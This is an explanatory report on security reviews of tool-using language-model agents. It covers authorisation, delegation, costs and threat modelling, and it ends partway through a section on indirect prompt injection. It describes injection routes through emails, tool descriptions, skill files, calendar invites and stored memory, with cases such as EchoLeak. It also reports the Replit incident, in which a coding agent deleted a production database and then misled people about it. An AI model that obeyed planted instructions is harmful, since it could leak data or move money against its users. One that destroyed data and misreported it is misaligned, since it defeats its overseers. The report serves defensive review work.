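# Security review of tool-using language model agents: tool authorisation, delegation and runtime budgets

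## What a tool-using agent is and what a security review of it asks

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it can call a tool, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email, and it reads the result before its next step. Because the software around the model carries out the model's requests, an agent that goes wrong can delete files, pay the wrong invoice or post private records publicly, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong only produces bad text. In a security review, reviewers examine one agent, as its owner runs it or plans to run it, to find out what harm it could do and what safeguards would prevent it. Most of the ideas they use come from operating systems research of the 1970s and 1980s, and they apply surprisingly well to agents.

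### The agent loop

The software around the model is the host. It builds the model's input, executes the tool calls and holds the passwords and keys. A guide for developers, Anthropic's *How tool use works*, puts the division of labour in one line: "The model never runs anything on its own." (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

Take a customer service agent with three tools: one reads a shared mailbox, one looks up orders and one issues refunds. An employee asks it to deal with a complaint about a broken kettle. The loop then runs like this:

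1. The host assembles the input: the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, and a description of each tool with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. Here it names the mailbox tool and a message number.
3. The host runs the code behind that tool.
4. The host adds the call and its result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
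5. The model emits another call, perhaps an order lookup and then a refund, and the host repeats steps 3 and 4 until the model gives a final answer or something else stops the run.

At step 4, the customer's email enters the same input as the company's instructions. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads.

The model also generates the arguments of a call, so a well-formed call doesn't prove that anyone asked for the values in it. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks about the weather without naming a place, and the model may fill in New York. A guessed city does little damage, but a guessed order number or amount could lead a refund tool to issue the wrong refund.

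Some tools run outside the operator's host. Anthropic runs web searches, web page fetches and some kinds of code on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before the operator's software receives a response. A check in the operator's host comes too late to stop those calls, so a reviewer needs to know where each tool runs.

### Credentials, MCP and sub-agents

A credential is a secret, such as a key or an access token, that a service accepts as proof of who is calling. In the usual design, the host or the tool's code attaches the credential to the outgoing request, and the model never reads it. This keeps the model from leaking the credential but doesn't prevent misuse, since an agent can still issue a refund with a payment key it cannot see.

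Many hosts reach external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host runs one client for each server it connects to, and each server offers tools. The host keeps the full conversation, passes each server only what it needs, and is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent.

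MCP standardises how a host requests a server's list of tools, how it calls a tool, and what results and errors look like. It leaves much of the security to whoever builds the host and the servers, so a reviewer who knows that an agent uses MCP still knows little about who checks its messages. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. It does require hosts to treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server. Authorisation is optional. Where a remote server uses it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send an access token with every request and the server to reject tokens that were not issued for it. A server on the same machine takes its credentials from the environment in which it starts.

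An agent can also hand part of its work to another agent. The agent that divides the task is the orchestrator, and the one that receives a part is a sub-agent, with its own loop and often its own tools. Sub-agents may delegate further (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*), so authority can pass through several programs between the person who started the task and the tool that finishes it. An orchestrator can use too many sub-agents for a person to approve each handoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the company's own tests this model coordinated hundreds of sub-agents, and sometimes more than a thousand.

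### How providers charge for a run

Providers bill by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters of English, and they price input and output separately. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 for the same amounts. Tool descriptions, tool calls and tool results all count toward the bill.

The host sends the whole conversation back at every step, so the input bill grows faster than the number of steps. If the first input has *b* tokens and each step adds *a* more, *n* calls to the model consume *nb* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. With a first input of 5,000 tokens and 2,000 more added at each step, the conversation is 103,000 tokens long by the 50th call, but the provider has processed 2.7 million input tokens, which cost $21.60 at Fable 5.2's full price. Doubling the number of calls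 to 100 raises the input cost to $83.20, nearly four times as much.

Caching can reduce this cost considerably. The provider stores the repeated part of the input and charges less to reread it, $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2. Storing text under the five-minute option in Anthropic's *Pricing* costs 25% more than ordinary input. If every step follows within five minutes of the last, the 50-call run costs about $1.55 in input. The price of the same work can therefore differ more than tenfold, depending on how the host is set up and how long the agent waits between steps.

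A GPT-6 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the usual rate for all its input and 1.5 times the usual rate for its output. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge $10 per thousand web searches, in addition to the tokens. Outsiders can affect the bill too, because they write much of what an agent reads. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens. Reading one costs a dollar at Fable 5.2's full input price, and the paper then stays in the conversation for every later call.

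### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may perform the requested action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined the two separately, and defined a principal as the entity that a system grants authorisations to and can hold accountable. An MCP server returns a 401 error when authentication fails because a token is missing or invalid, and a 403 error when authorisation fails because a valid token lacks the required permissions.

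In a remote MCP set-up, different servers mostly handle the two jobs. An authorisation server identifies the user and issues a token that records what the user granted. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the tool server then checks whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows this call.

Agents make it easy to mistake authentication for authorisation. When the customer service agent issues a refund, the payment company checks the key, finds that it belongs to the retailer, and pays. The key correctly authenticates the retailer, but it doesn't show whether anyone with the right to approve this refund for this customer did so. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, attribute the problem to the four different parties that may be involved in one action: the user who requested the task, the agent that chose the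 action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call. In an ordinary application, a logged-in user presses a "refund" button, so the link between the person and the action is short.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles for protecting computer systems, and a review of an agent relies most on two of them.

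Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline booking clerk who can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply. The airline may not want him to print the list of everyone on the flight. Similarly, the customer service agent needs to read the shared mailbox but not delete from it, and its refund tool can refuse any sum above the price of the order. Least privilege limits the damage whether the cause is an attacker, a bug or a bad guess by the model.

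Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. An agent that receives a broad token at the start of a session and then works for six hours without further checks relies on an old check in this way. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding authorisation at each tool call. MCP's guidance on tools that keep state applies the same principle on a small scale. A shopping tool might create a basket and return its identifier, which the model passes along in later calls. The identifier only names the basket, so a server that has authenticated its callers should check on every call that the caller may use that basket.

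The check also has to sit in code that the model cannot override. Muruaga gives the example of the instruction "always ask before deleting", which the model may ignore when it is written into the prompt. A policy enforcement point is code outside the model that can refuse a call before it runs, whether or not the model follows the instruction.

### The confused deputy

A program can pass every access check and still do damage. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics on its use in a file there, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing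 file and gave it to the compiler. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not whether the user could, which was what mattered. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and "had no way to keep them apart". The compiler was a confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them.

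Narrower permissions would have solved only part of the problem. If the compiler could have written only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but the user could still have named the statistics file as the output file and ruined it. Hardy also considered having the compiler check the file names it received, but he saw no workable rule, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program declare whose authority it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give only a capability he already had.

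The customer service agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It uses the retailer's payment key on the employee's behalf, while reading messages from customers who have no right to issue refunds. If anything, its position is worse, because the compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names, whereas an agent receives instructions and data as one run of text. Each agent added to a chain is another deputy that could be misled in this way.

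### What a security review is

A reviewer examines one deployment, which consists of a specific model in a specific host with its tools, credentials and limits. The reviewer gathers evidence from code, configuration, live tests and logs, then produces a list of findings. Each finding describes a weakness, the evidence for it and what could follow from it. The company's own security staff or an outside firm can do the review. It helps if the reviewers did not build the agent, since builders tend to test the cases they had in mind. The natural time for a review is before the agent gets real credentials, and again whenever the model, tools or permissions change. The tools can change without any action by the owner, because an MCP server may alter its list of tools at any time.

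A security review has to cover the whole agent, since tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, as Model Context Protocol (2026) observed in March. A tool that reads a mailbox and a tool that posts to the web may each pass inspection alone, but an agent with both can expose private mail to a stranger.

A benchmark run puts a model through a fixed set of tasks, usually with simulated tools, and yields a score that people can compare across models. A reviewer can learn from the score how often the model obeyed planted instructions in the test, but not whether the refund tool she is reviewing has a ceiling. Muruaga's evaluation did not depend on the model's behaviour. He inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as though the model had already followed the attacker's instructions, and checked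 whether the enforcement code stopped it. A reviewer can do the same on a live system.

In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to reach a goal, such as extracting a customer's address. They can prove that a route exists by finding one, but failing to find one proves little. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that security is a negative requirement, the absence of any unauthorised use, so demonstrating it would require anticipating every threat. They added that penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all found a way in. A security review can include a red-team exercise, but it also covers permissions that no attacker tried.

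Three questions organise the work.

**What may the agent do?** The answer covers every tool call the host would execute, with any arguments and in any order, which is usually far more than the agent does on a normal day. The customer service agent, for example, can refund any customer any amount unless some code blocks the call.

**What are its sub-agents allowed to do?** If the agent hands the order lookup to a sub-agent, the sub-agent may get access to only the order database, or it may also inherit access to the mailbox and the payment key. Many hosts make the second arrangement easier to build.

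**How much may it spend?** The provider charges for every step, and permission to make a call doesn't by itself limit how often the agent makes it. An agent can therefore run up a ruinous bill for its owner without exceeding its permissions or leaking anything.

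## Mapping the agent's tools, data, authority and likely attackers

A review starts by mapping the agent's tools, the data and credentials those tools use, the people and programs that can give the agent instructions, and the outsiders whose text it reads. The reviewer needs this map before she can say what the agent may do or spend. Published guidance helps her decide what to map and then which risks to look for.

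### Deciding what the review covers

Security engineers call this work threat modelling. *Agentic AI* (2025), a free guide from the nonprofit-led Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes it as a repeatable way to find and reduce security risks by looking at a system as an adversary would. The guide adopts four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough.

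Older threat-modelling methods such as STRIDE were developed for conventional software, and OWASP considers them in need of extension for AI. It points readers to MAESTRO, which extends STRIDE and goes through an agent's architecture layer by layer. OWASP itself works from a diagram of an agent's parts rather than a named method, partly because formal methods can put newcomers off. The parts are the application, the agent, one or more models, the tools and other services, long-term memory, and any data stores the agent searches. A system with several agents also has messages between them and often a coordinating agent.

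Text that an agent stored in memory last month can enter its input today, so a reviewer has to ask who could have written it. Memory is easy to leave off the map because people tend to think of it as part of the agent.

Governments have mostly addressed the earlier decision of how much to let an agent do at all. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, for government, critical infrastructure and industry (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, highlighted privilege escalation, emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability as new risks. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, divided the risks into five areas, which TechInformed lists as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

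The agencies advise against giving an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Ideally, organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. An agent that pays invoices falls outside that advice. Its owner may have good reasons for using it, and a reviewer should ask what they are.

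The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks organisations to consider three cases before deployment: the agent misunderstands its task, it exceeds its intended scope, or someone manipulates it. Only the last requires an attacker, so the map also has to help reviewers find possible accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* adds that the NCSC wants agents to have the minimum access they need for the shortest time.

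On 20 August the NCSC followed up with interim advice, prompted by several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the NCSC was still working on formal guidance. The interim advice asks organisations to assess how much autonomy an agent needs and to learn what safeguards the underlying model already has. They should also make each action attributable to a particular system or user, and keep a way to shut the agent down quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A reviewer's map should therefore show who can stop the agent as well as who can start it.

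### Who holds authority and where content comes from

A list of components doesn't show whose authority an agent uses. Surapani and colleagues add that information with a hierarchy of principals in five layers, which they number from zero:

0. The human user, or the person whose data the task concerns. Every later action should trace back to something this person delegated.
1. The operator, which is the organisation that chooses the model and tools, sets policy and supplies the credentials.
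2. The orchestrator, which interprets the request, divides it up and selects tools.
3. The sub-agents, which may have their own instructions, memory and credentials.
4. The tool endpoints, such as databases, mailboxes and payment services, which carry out the final operation.

Separating the user from the operator matters because each can limit the other. A user may ask for something that the operator's policy forbids, and an operator may connect tools that a particular user has no right to use. In the customer service example, the retailer is the operator and the employee is the user. The retailer may let only supervisors approve large refunds.

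The layers describe authority, which often takes a different route from data, so Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs. The principal and delegation graph shows which parties have authority and who gave it to them. In a well-designed system, authority narrows at each handoff, which is called attenuation. The graph can branch and merge, since two agents may both delegate to a third.

The information and provenance graph traces the paths content can take from its sources to the places where it has an effect, such as an outgoing email or a payment. The sources include the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results.

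A tool endpoint appears in both graphs. A mailbox, for example, is a target in the authority graph because the agent needs permission to read it, and a source in the content graph because it supplies the text of its messages. A reviewer who drew only the authority graph would miss the customer with the broken kettle, because nobody delegated anything to him. In the content graph, he is at the start of a path that runs from his email, through the model's input, to the refund tool.

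When the agent proposes a tool call, the authority graph shows what authority is available for it, and the content graph shows whether the text that prompted the call was allowed to trigger it. Surapani and colleagues describe each call by its chain of principals, its operation, target and arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from. They intend this as a shared vocabulary, without formal semantics. Reviewers can also use it as a check by picking a call from the logs and trying to fill in each item, though many hosts record little beyond the operation and arguments.

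A map also goes out of date. If the owner approves an agent to read a calendar and later connects it to email, the agent can do much more, although nobody has deployed new code. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval after such changes, and suggest that organisations record which tools each agent can call, which data sources can influence it, which sub-agents it can create and who is accountable for it. Some agents won't be on any register, because an employee built them with a personal access grant or a shared key. The services they call may then receive only a generic key, so the reviewer has to trace the keys back to the people using them.

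### Lists of risks to check against the map

Once the map exists, a reviewer can check where each risk on a published list could occur. Three recent lists are useful for reviewing agents, and they have different gaps.

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It had more than 100 contributors, and reviewers from organisations including the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. The summaries below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The incidents come from the list's announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

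| Risk | What happens | Named incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits inherited credentials or delegated trust | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's tool, plugin or agent is malicious or compromised | GitHub MCP exploit |
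| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that nobody intended to run | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False content in storage distorts later decisions | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through agents and tools | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
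| Rogue agents | An agent drifts from its purpose or comes under hostile control | Replit |

In the EchoLeak attack, an email carried hidden instructions to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Copilot leaked data using the victim's permissions, without the victim having to click on anything (Sotiropoulos, 2026, *Agentic Security*). The Replit case seems to have needed no attacker. A coding agent invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers about the deletion.

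Of the three lists, this one covers delegation best, in its entries on identity and privilege abuse, inter-agent communication and cascading failures. In the announcement, Sotiropoulos illustrates all three entries with scenarios rather than named incidents. In one scenario, a coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. The scenarios are plausible, but a reviewer can learn little from them about how often such failures happen.

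None of the ten headings is specifically about spending, so a reviewer who worked only from them could easily miss it. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* notes that a companion taxonomy links tool misuse to "resource overload", which includes loops and runaway use of paid services.

OWASP's separate list for language model applications does cover spending, under unbounded consumption. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the August 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for searching), and careless handling of the model's output.

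Unbounded consumption means that an application allows excessive and uncontrolled use of its model. Attackers can exploit this to disrupt the service, run up an unsustainable bill or copy the model by collecting its answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the risk rose from tenth to sixth in OWASP's ranking, which OWASP attributed to the resources and costs needed to deal with it. OWASP advises limiting how many requests one source can make in a given period. These limits suit chatbots better than agents, because a single permitted request to an agent can set off hundreds of model calls.

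Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and a reviewer can check each tool for all three separately. A refund tool that can also change customer addresses has excessive functionality. If it can refund more than the price of the order, it has excessive permissions, and if it can issue large refunds without a person's approval, it has excessive autonomy.

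The rankings combine expert opinion with incident records. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' views against thousands of real cases, the first edition to do so according to Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells agent security. He said that opinion and the records match most clearly on excessive agency. They differ sharply on prompt injection, which would not make the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP suggests that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, but the same explanation could be used to defend ranking any risk with few recorded cases. Prompt injection's top ranking is therefore best read as expert judgement, not as a measure of frequency.

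The list was not written only for agents, and none of its headings deals with handoffs between agents. OWASP (2026) therefore maps its entries to the agentic list and to frameworks from NIST and other bodies.

The remaining list looks closely at the machine on which the agent runs. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent as a tuple *A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*), where *M* is the model, *T* the set of tools, *E* the environment in which they run and *P* the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when *P* exceeds what the task needs and the excess spreads through the tools. Goel, who works at Microsoft, sorts the risks into six categories:

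- Capability-intent mismatch: the agent has tools that its purpose doesn't require, such as a full command line for a job that only involves reading files.
- Ambient authority leakage: the tools pick up credentials simply because of where they run, for example cloud keys stored on the same machine.
- Indirect secret exposure: a password or key gets out through a log or an error message.
- State persistence: a change that the agent makes to a file or setting affects later work.
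- Prompt injection: hostile text overrides the agent's instructions and leads to tool calls.
- Composition: a sequence of individually safe calls does something unsafe.

A map can stop too early if the reviewer doesn't trace what each tool sets in motion. In one of Goel's scenarios, a coding agent runs in a restricted container but can start an automated pipeline that tests and deploys software. The pipeline holds production credentials, so the agent can act with far more authority than the container alone would give it. In another scenario, an assistant works under company-wide credentials, and employees use it to fetch documents that they could not open themselves.

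Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1, a model that OpenAI has since superseded. He tested four of the risks, each in ten runs without a defence and ten with one. Without a defence, the agent used a more powerful tool than it needed in 40% of runs and followed planted instructions in 90%. It exposed secrets from its environment in every run, as did the pipeline scripts it executed. Restricting the tools, removing the secrets from the environment and checking the scripts against a policy each brought the corresponding unsafe rate to zero. Filtering content for planted instructions only reduced the rate at which the agent followed them to 50%.

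The pattern supports limiting what the agent can reach, although ten runs is a small sample. An agent that misbehaved a quarter of the time would get through ten runs without a fault about 6% of the time. Goel presents the rates as an illustration, not as an estimate of how common the problems are.

Goel's taxonomy is the most useful of the three for working out what the agent may do through its environment. However, it has no category for handoffs to sub-agents or for spending, and rate limits appear only in its design guidelines. A reviewer of an agent with both sub-agents and a budget also needs at least the two OWASP lists.

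### A worked example: the invoice assistant

Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant whose user asks it to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The assistant can pass work to a finance sub-agent with access to a payment tool. The table adds invented but ordinary details to this example. The assistant is the orchestrator and uses the first three tools, and the finance sub-agent uses the other two.

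| Tool | Data | Side effects | Reversible? | Credential | Exposure to untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read inbox | All mail sent to the accounts department, with attachments | None, but the text enters the assistant's input | Nothing to undo | Mailbox token that also permits sending and deleting | Direct: anyone with the address can write to it |
| Send email | Anything in the assistant's conversation | A message leaves the company | No | The same mailbox token | Direct: the model picks the recipient and wording after reading incoming mail |
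| Hand work to finance sub-agent | Whatever the assistant puts in the handoff | Starts a second agent loop, with its own bill | Partly: the host can stop the loop but not undo its calls | None for the handoff itself | Indirect: the handoff may repeat text from an email |
| Look up supplier | Names, addresses and bank details | None | Nothing to undo | Read-only database account | Some: suppliers fill in part of their own records |
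| Make payment | Payee, amount and the company's account | Money leaves the company | Seldom, and only if the bank or the payee cooperates | The company's payment key | Indirect: the payee and amount may come from an email |

The reviewer should fill in such a table from code, configuration and the permissions attached to each credential, because tool names are a poor guide. In this example, the token for "Read inbox" can also delete mail, and a flaw in the tool's code could expose that power. Goel calls this a capability-intent mismatch, and a read-only token would remove it.

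The content graph shows that text can travel from an email to the assistant, then into the handoff to the sub-agent, and finally into the arguments of a payment. A reviewer who inspects the payment tool alone would not see this path, because no outsider can call the tool and the sub-agent that calls it never opens the inbox. Surapani and colleagues trace an attack along this path, in which the sub-agent receives no indication that the user had authorised only a summary.

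Another, shorter attack path involves no money. The assistant can read the inbox and send email, so it could forward a supplier's bank details to a stranger. Removing the payment tool would leave this path open, though that tool may get most of the attention in a review.

Reversibility helps the reviewer decide what to test first. A bad supplier lookup does little harm, and the host can repeat it. A payment or an email to the wrong person can't be taken back, and a log only records the mistake. Calls that have irreversible effects and can take arguments from untrusted text need the earliest and most thorough tests. In this table, those are the payment and the outgoing email.

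The table doesn't show how a run begins. If a clerk has to start each run, outsiders can influence what the assistant reads but not how often it runs. If every incoming message starts a run, anyone who knows the address can also make the company pay for more model calls. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that public-facing agents are more exposed to untrusted input. An assistant that reads an accounts inbox has this exposure even when only employees talk to it, because outsiders can email the inbox.

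### Stating who might attack and what to trust

Reviewers use the map to write a threat model, which makes their assumptions explicit. It lists the assets the owner wants to protect, what each attacker can do, and which components the reviewers assume are trustworthy. Readers can then see which results depend on which assumptions.

Surapani and colleagues identify possible adversaries throughout the system. A user may carelessly or maliciously exceed their authority. An outsider may control an email, web page or document that a tool returns, and a compromised sub-agent may mislead the orchestrator. A tool provider may misdescribe what its tool does. Someone on the network may intercept or replay calls, and an insider may issue overly broad credentials.

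Reviewers look for six kinds of failure: tool calls without sufficient authority, authority that grows as it passes down the delegation chain, confused deputies, prompt injection that gets around authorisation, leaks that combine a permitted read with a permitted transmission, and actions that nobody can trace to a responsible person. They exclude tampering with the model's weights or training, and attacks on hardware, unless these directly affect authorisation while the agent runs.

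Goel assumes less capable attackers. They can plant text in whatever the agent reads, but they can't change its code or infrastructure, and he assumes the underlying systems work as designed. These narrower assumptions make it easier to show that an agent can do harm without any software flaw, but they leave out insiders and dishonest tool providers. Neither model treats the agent as malicious. Goel calls it benign but fallible, while Surapani and colleagues treat its output as a proposal that other code must authorise.

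For the invoice assistant, a short threat model might state the following:

- The assets are the company's money, its suppliers' bank details, the mail in the accounts inbox, the mailbox token and payment key, and the budget for model calls.
- An outside attacker can send any number of emails with any text or attachment, and may control a real supplier's email account. He can't log in to the host or read its credentials.
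- An inside attacker can give the assistant instructions but has no right to approve payments.
- The review trusts the host's code, the payment company and the supplier database software. It doesn't trust email, the supplier-written parts of the database, the model's choice of tool calls or the assistant's account of what the user wanted.
- The review leaves out attacks on the model's training and on the hardware.

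Each line affects what the reviewer does next. Because the outside attacker may control a real supplier's account, checking that an invoice came from a known address won't be enough. The inside attacker is a reason to test what happens when an employee without payment rights asks for a payment politely and directly, with no hidden instructions.

The line listing what is trusted needs the most care, because the reviewer won't look for faults in anything named there. If the company runs the payment tool itself, it may be reasonable to trust the code once someone has read it. If another firm runs the tool and can change it overnight, the reviewer should either record which version she examined or treat the tool as untrusted and test how the host handles its failures and misbehaviour.

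## How instructions hidden in tool content redirect an agent

A reviewer can't judge the invoice assistant only by what its users are likely to ask, because an outsider can put instructions in front of the model by emailing the assistant. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

### One stream of text

A language model receives everything the host sends it as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for data. Databases avoid a similar problem by letting a program send a query with a blank in it and supply the value, such as a customer's name, separately. The database then treats the name as data, even if someone has typed a command there. Hosts do mark for the model where the user's request or a tool result begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a tool result, but no code enforces that priority.

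Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, describe the agent loop in notation that shows where outside text gets in. At step *t* the model chooses an action

*a*ₜ ~ *π*(*m*ₜ, *D*)

where *m*ₜ is the agent's record of the task so far, *D* is the set of descriptions of all the tools it can see, and *π* is the model, which gives each possible action some probability. If the action is a tool call, it returns a result *y*ₜ₊₁, which goes into the record:

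*m*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*m*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *y*ₜ₊₁)

An instruction planted in a single tool result can affect every later choice the agent makes, while one planted in a tool description can affect every choice from the start, including choices about other tools.

Filtering out planted instructions is hard because legitimate emails also contain instructions. A supplier may ask the accounts department to use a new bank account from next month, and a fraudster may send exactly the same words. The emails differ in who sent them and what the sender has a right to ask for, and a filter can't determine either from the wording. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) makes this point about an attack email that could pass for ordinary instructions to its human recipient. It describes the model as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, without using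 the term.

In 2022, researchers mostly worried about users who typed commands to override a chatbot's instructions. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* that an attacker could redirect a model without prompting it directly. They steered Microsoft's Bing Chat by planting text where the model would later read it, such as on a web page. Few products of the time could do much more than search and summarise, so the researchers tried many of the more serious attacks on applications they had built themselves, including instructions that persisted in an agent's memory and instructions that spread by email.

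Agents have since gained access to real mailboxes and payment keys, and hidden instructions can still redirect them. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

### Five routes into the model's input

Many hosts can ask the user to approve a tool call before it runs, showing the tool's name and arguments. How much this approval step helps depends on how the attacker's text reached the model.

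| Route | Who controls the text | When the model reads it | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result from a legitimate tool | Anyone who can write to the source, for example by sending an email | After the tool runs | Any harmful call that follows, but not the text that prompted it |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes the tool or runs its server | At every step, even if the agent never calls the tool | Any harmful call, which may go to a different and trustworthy tool |
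| Skill file | The file's author, and anyone able to change it later | When the host loads the skill | The whole file, if the user reads it before installing it |
| Stored memory | Whoever wrote the content that the agent saved | Whenever the host retrieves it, perhaps weeks later | Any harmful call, long after the source has gone from view |
| Interference from another tool | That tool's developer | Its description at every step, its output after it runs | A call to what looks like a helpful tool |

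With the first route, the tool works as designed, so inspecting its code reveals nothing wrong. For example, the sender of a bank transfer can usually attach a short message. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) found in testing that a single transfer of as little as one cent could make the Dutch bank's assistant deliver convincing phishing messages. An approval step would not necessarily have helped, because the assistant would have delivered the phishing message in its answer to the customer rather than through a tool call.

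Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes an attack tool that hides instructions in the agenda of a calendar invitation. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant that summarises the week may read the instructions before its user has accepted anything. A user who approves "read calendar" does so before the text enters the conversation. They might not see it even if they open the invitation, because attackers can make text white on a white background.

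Tool descriptions are a less obvious risk because people tend to think of them as part of the software. Shi and colleagues studied attacks that alter one tool's description to make the agent misuse another tool. Under MCP, the operator of a weather server could use its tool's description to try to influence payments made through a different server. The agent may never call the weather tool, in which case the user would not be asked to approve it. The user might be asked to approve the payment, but that request would be for a genuine payment tool.

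The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They altered only the descriptions of tools that the agent seldom used, not the tools' code. The attacks aimed to make the agent send money to the attacker, forward emails, post to a channel used for leaks or reserve a hotel. These often succeeded despite existing defences, and the agent still completed most of its legitimate tasks, so a user who judged it by its results would have noticed little. The test favoured the attacker because nearly half the tools in each set had altered descriptions. The test also used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

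A skill file is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent how to do a particular kind of job. The model is supposed to follow the file, so even a host that perfectly separated instructions from data would still pass a malicious skill to the model as instructions. Reading the file and its scripts before installation may reveal the problem, but a later update can change them. Public repositories are a risky source of skill files. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm ESET had found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

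Stored memory lets an attack cause harm long after the agent reads the malicious text. Forcepoint, another security firm, published a threat model for this route in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that the agent retrieves and relies on in an unrelated task weeks later. By then the page may have changed. If the invoice assistant had stored a false bank account for a supplier, a clerk approving the next payment would see the supplier's correct name and the usual amount. She could trace the false account to the page only if the assistant had recorded where each memory came from.

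### When one tool exploits another

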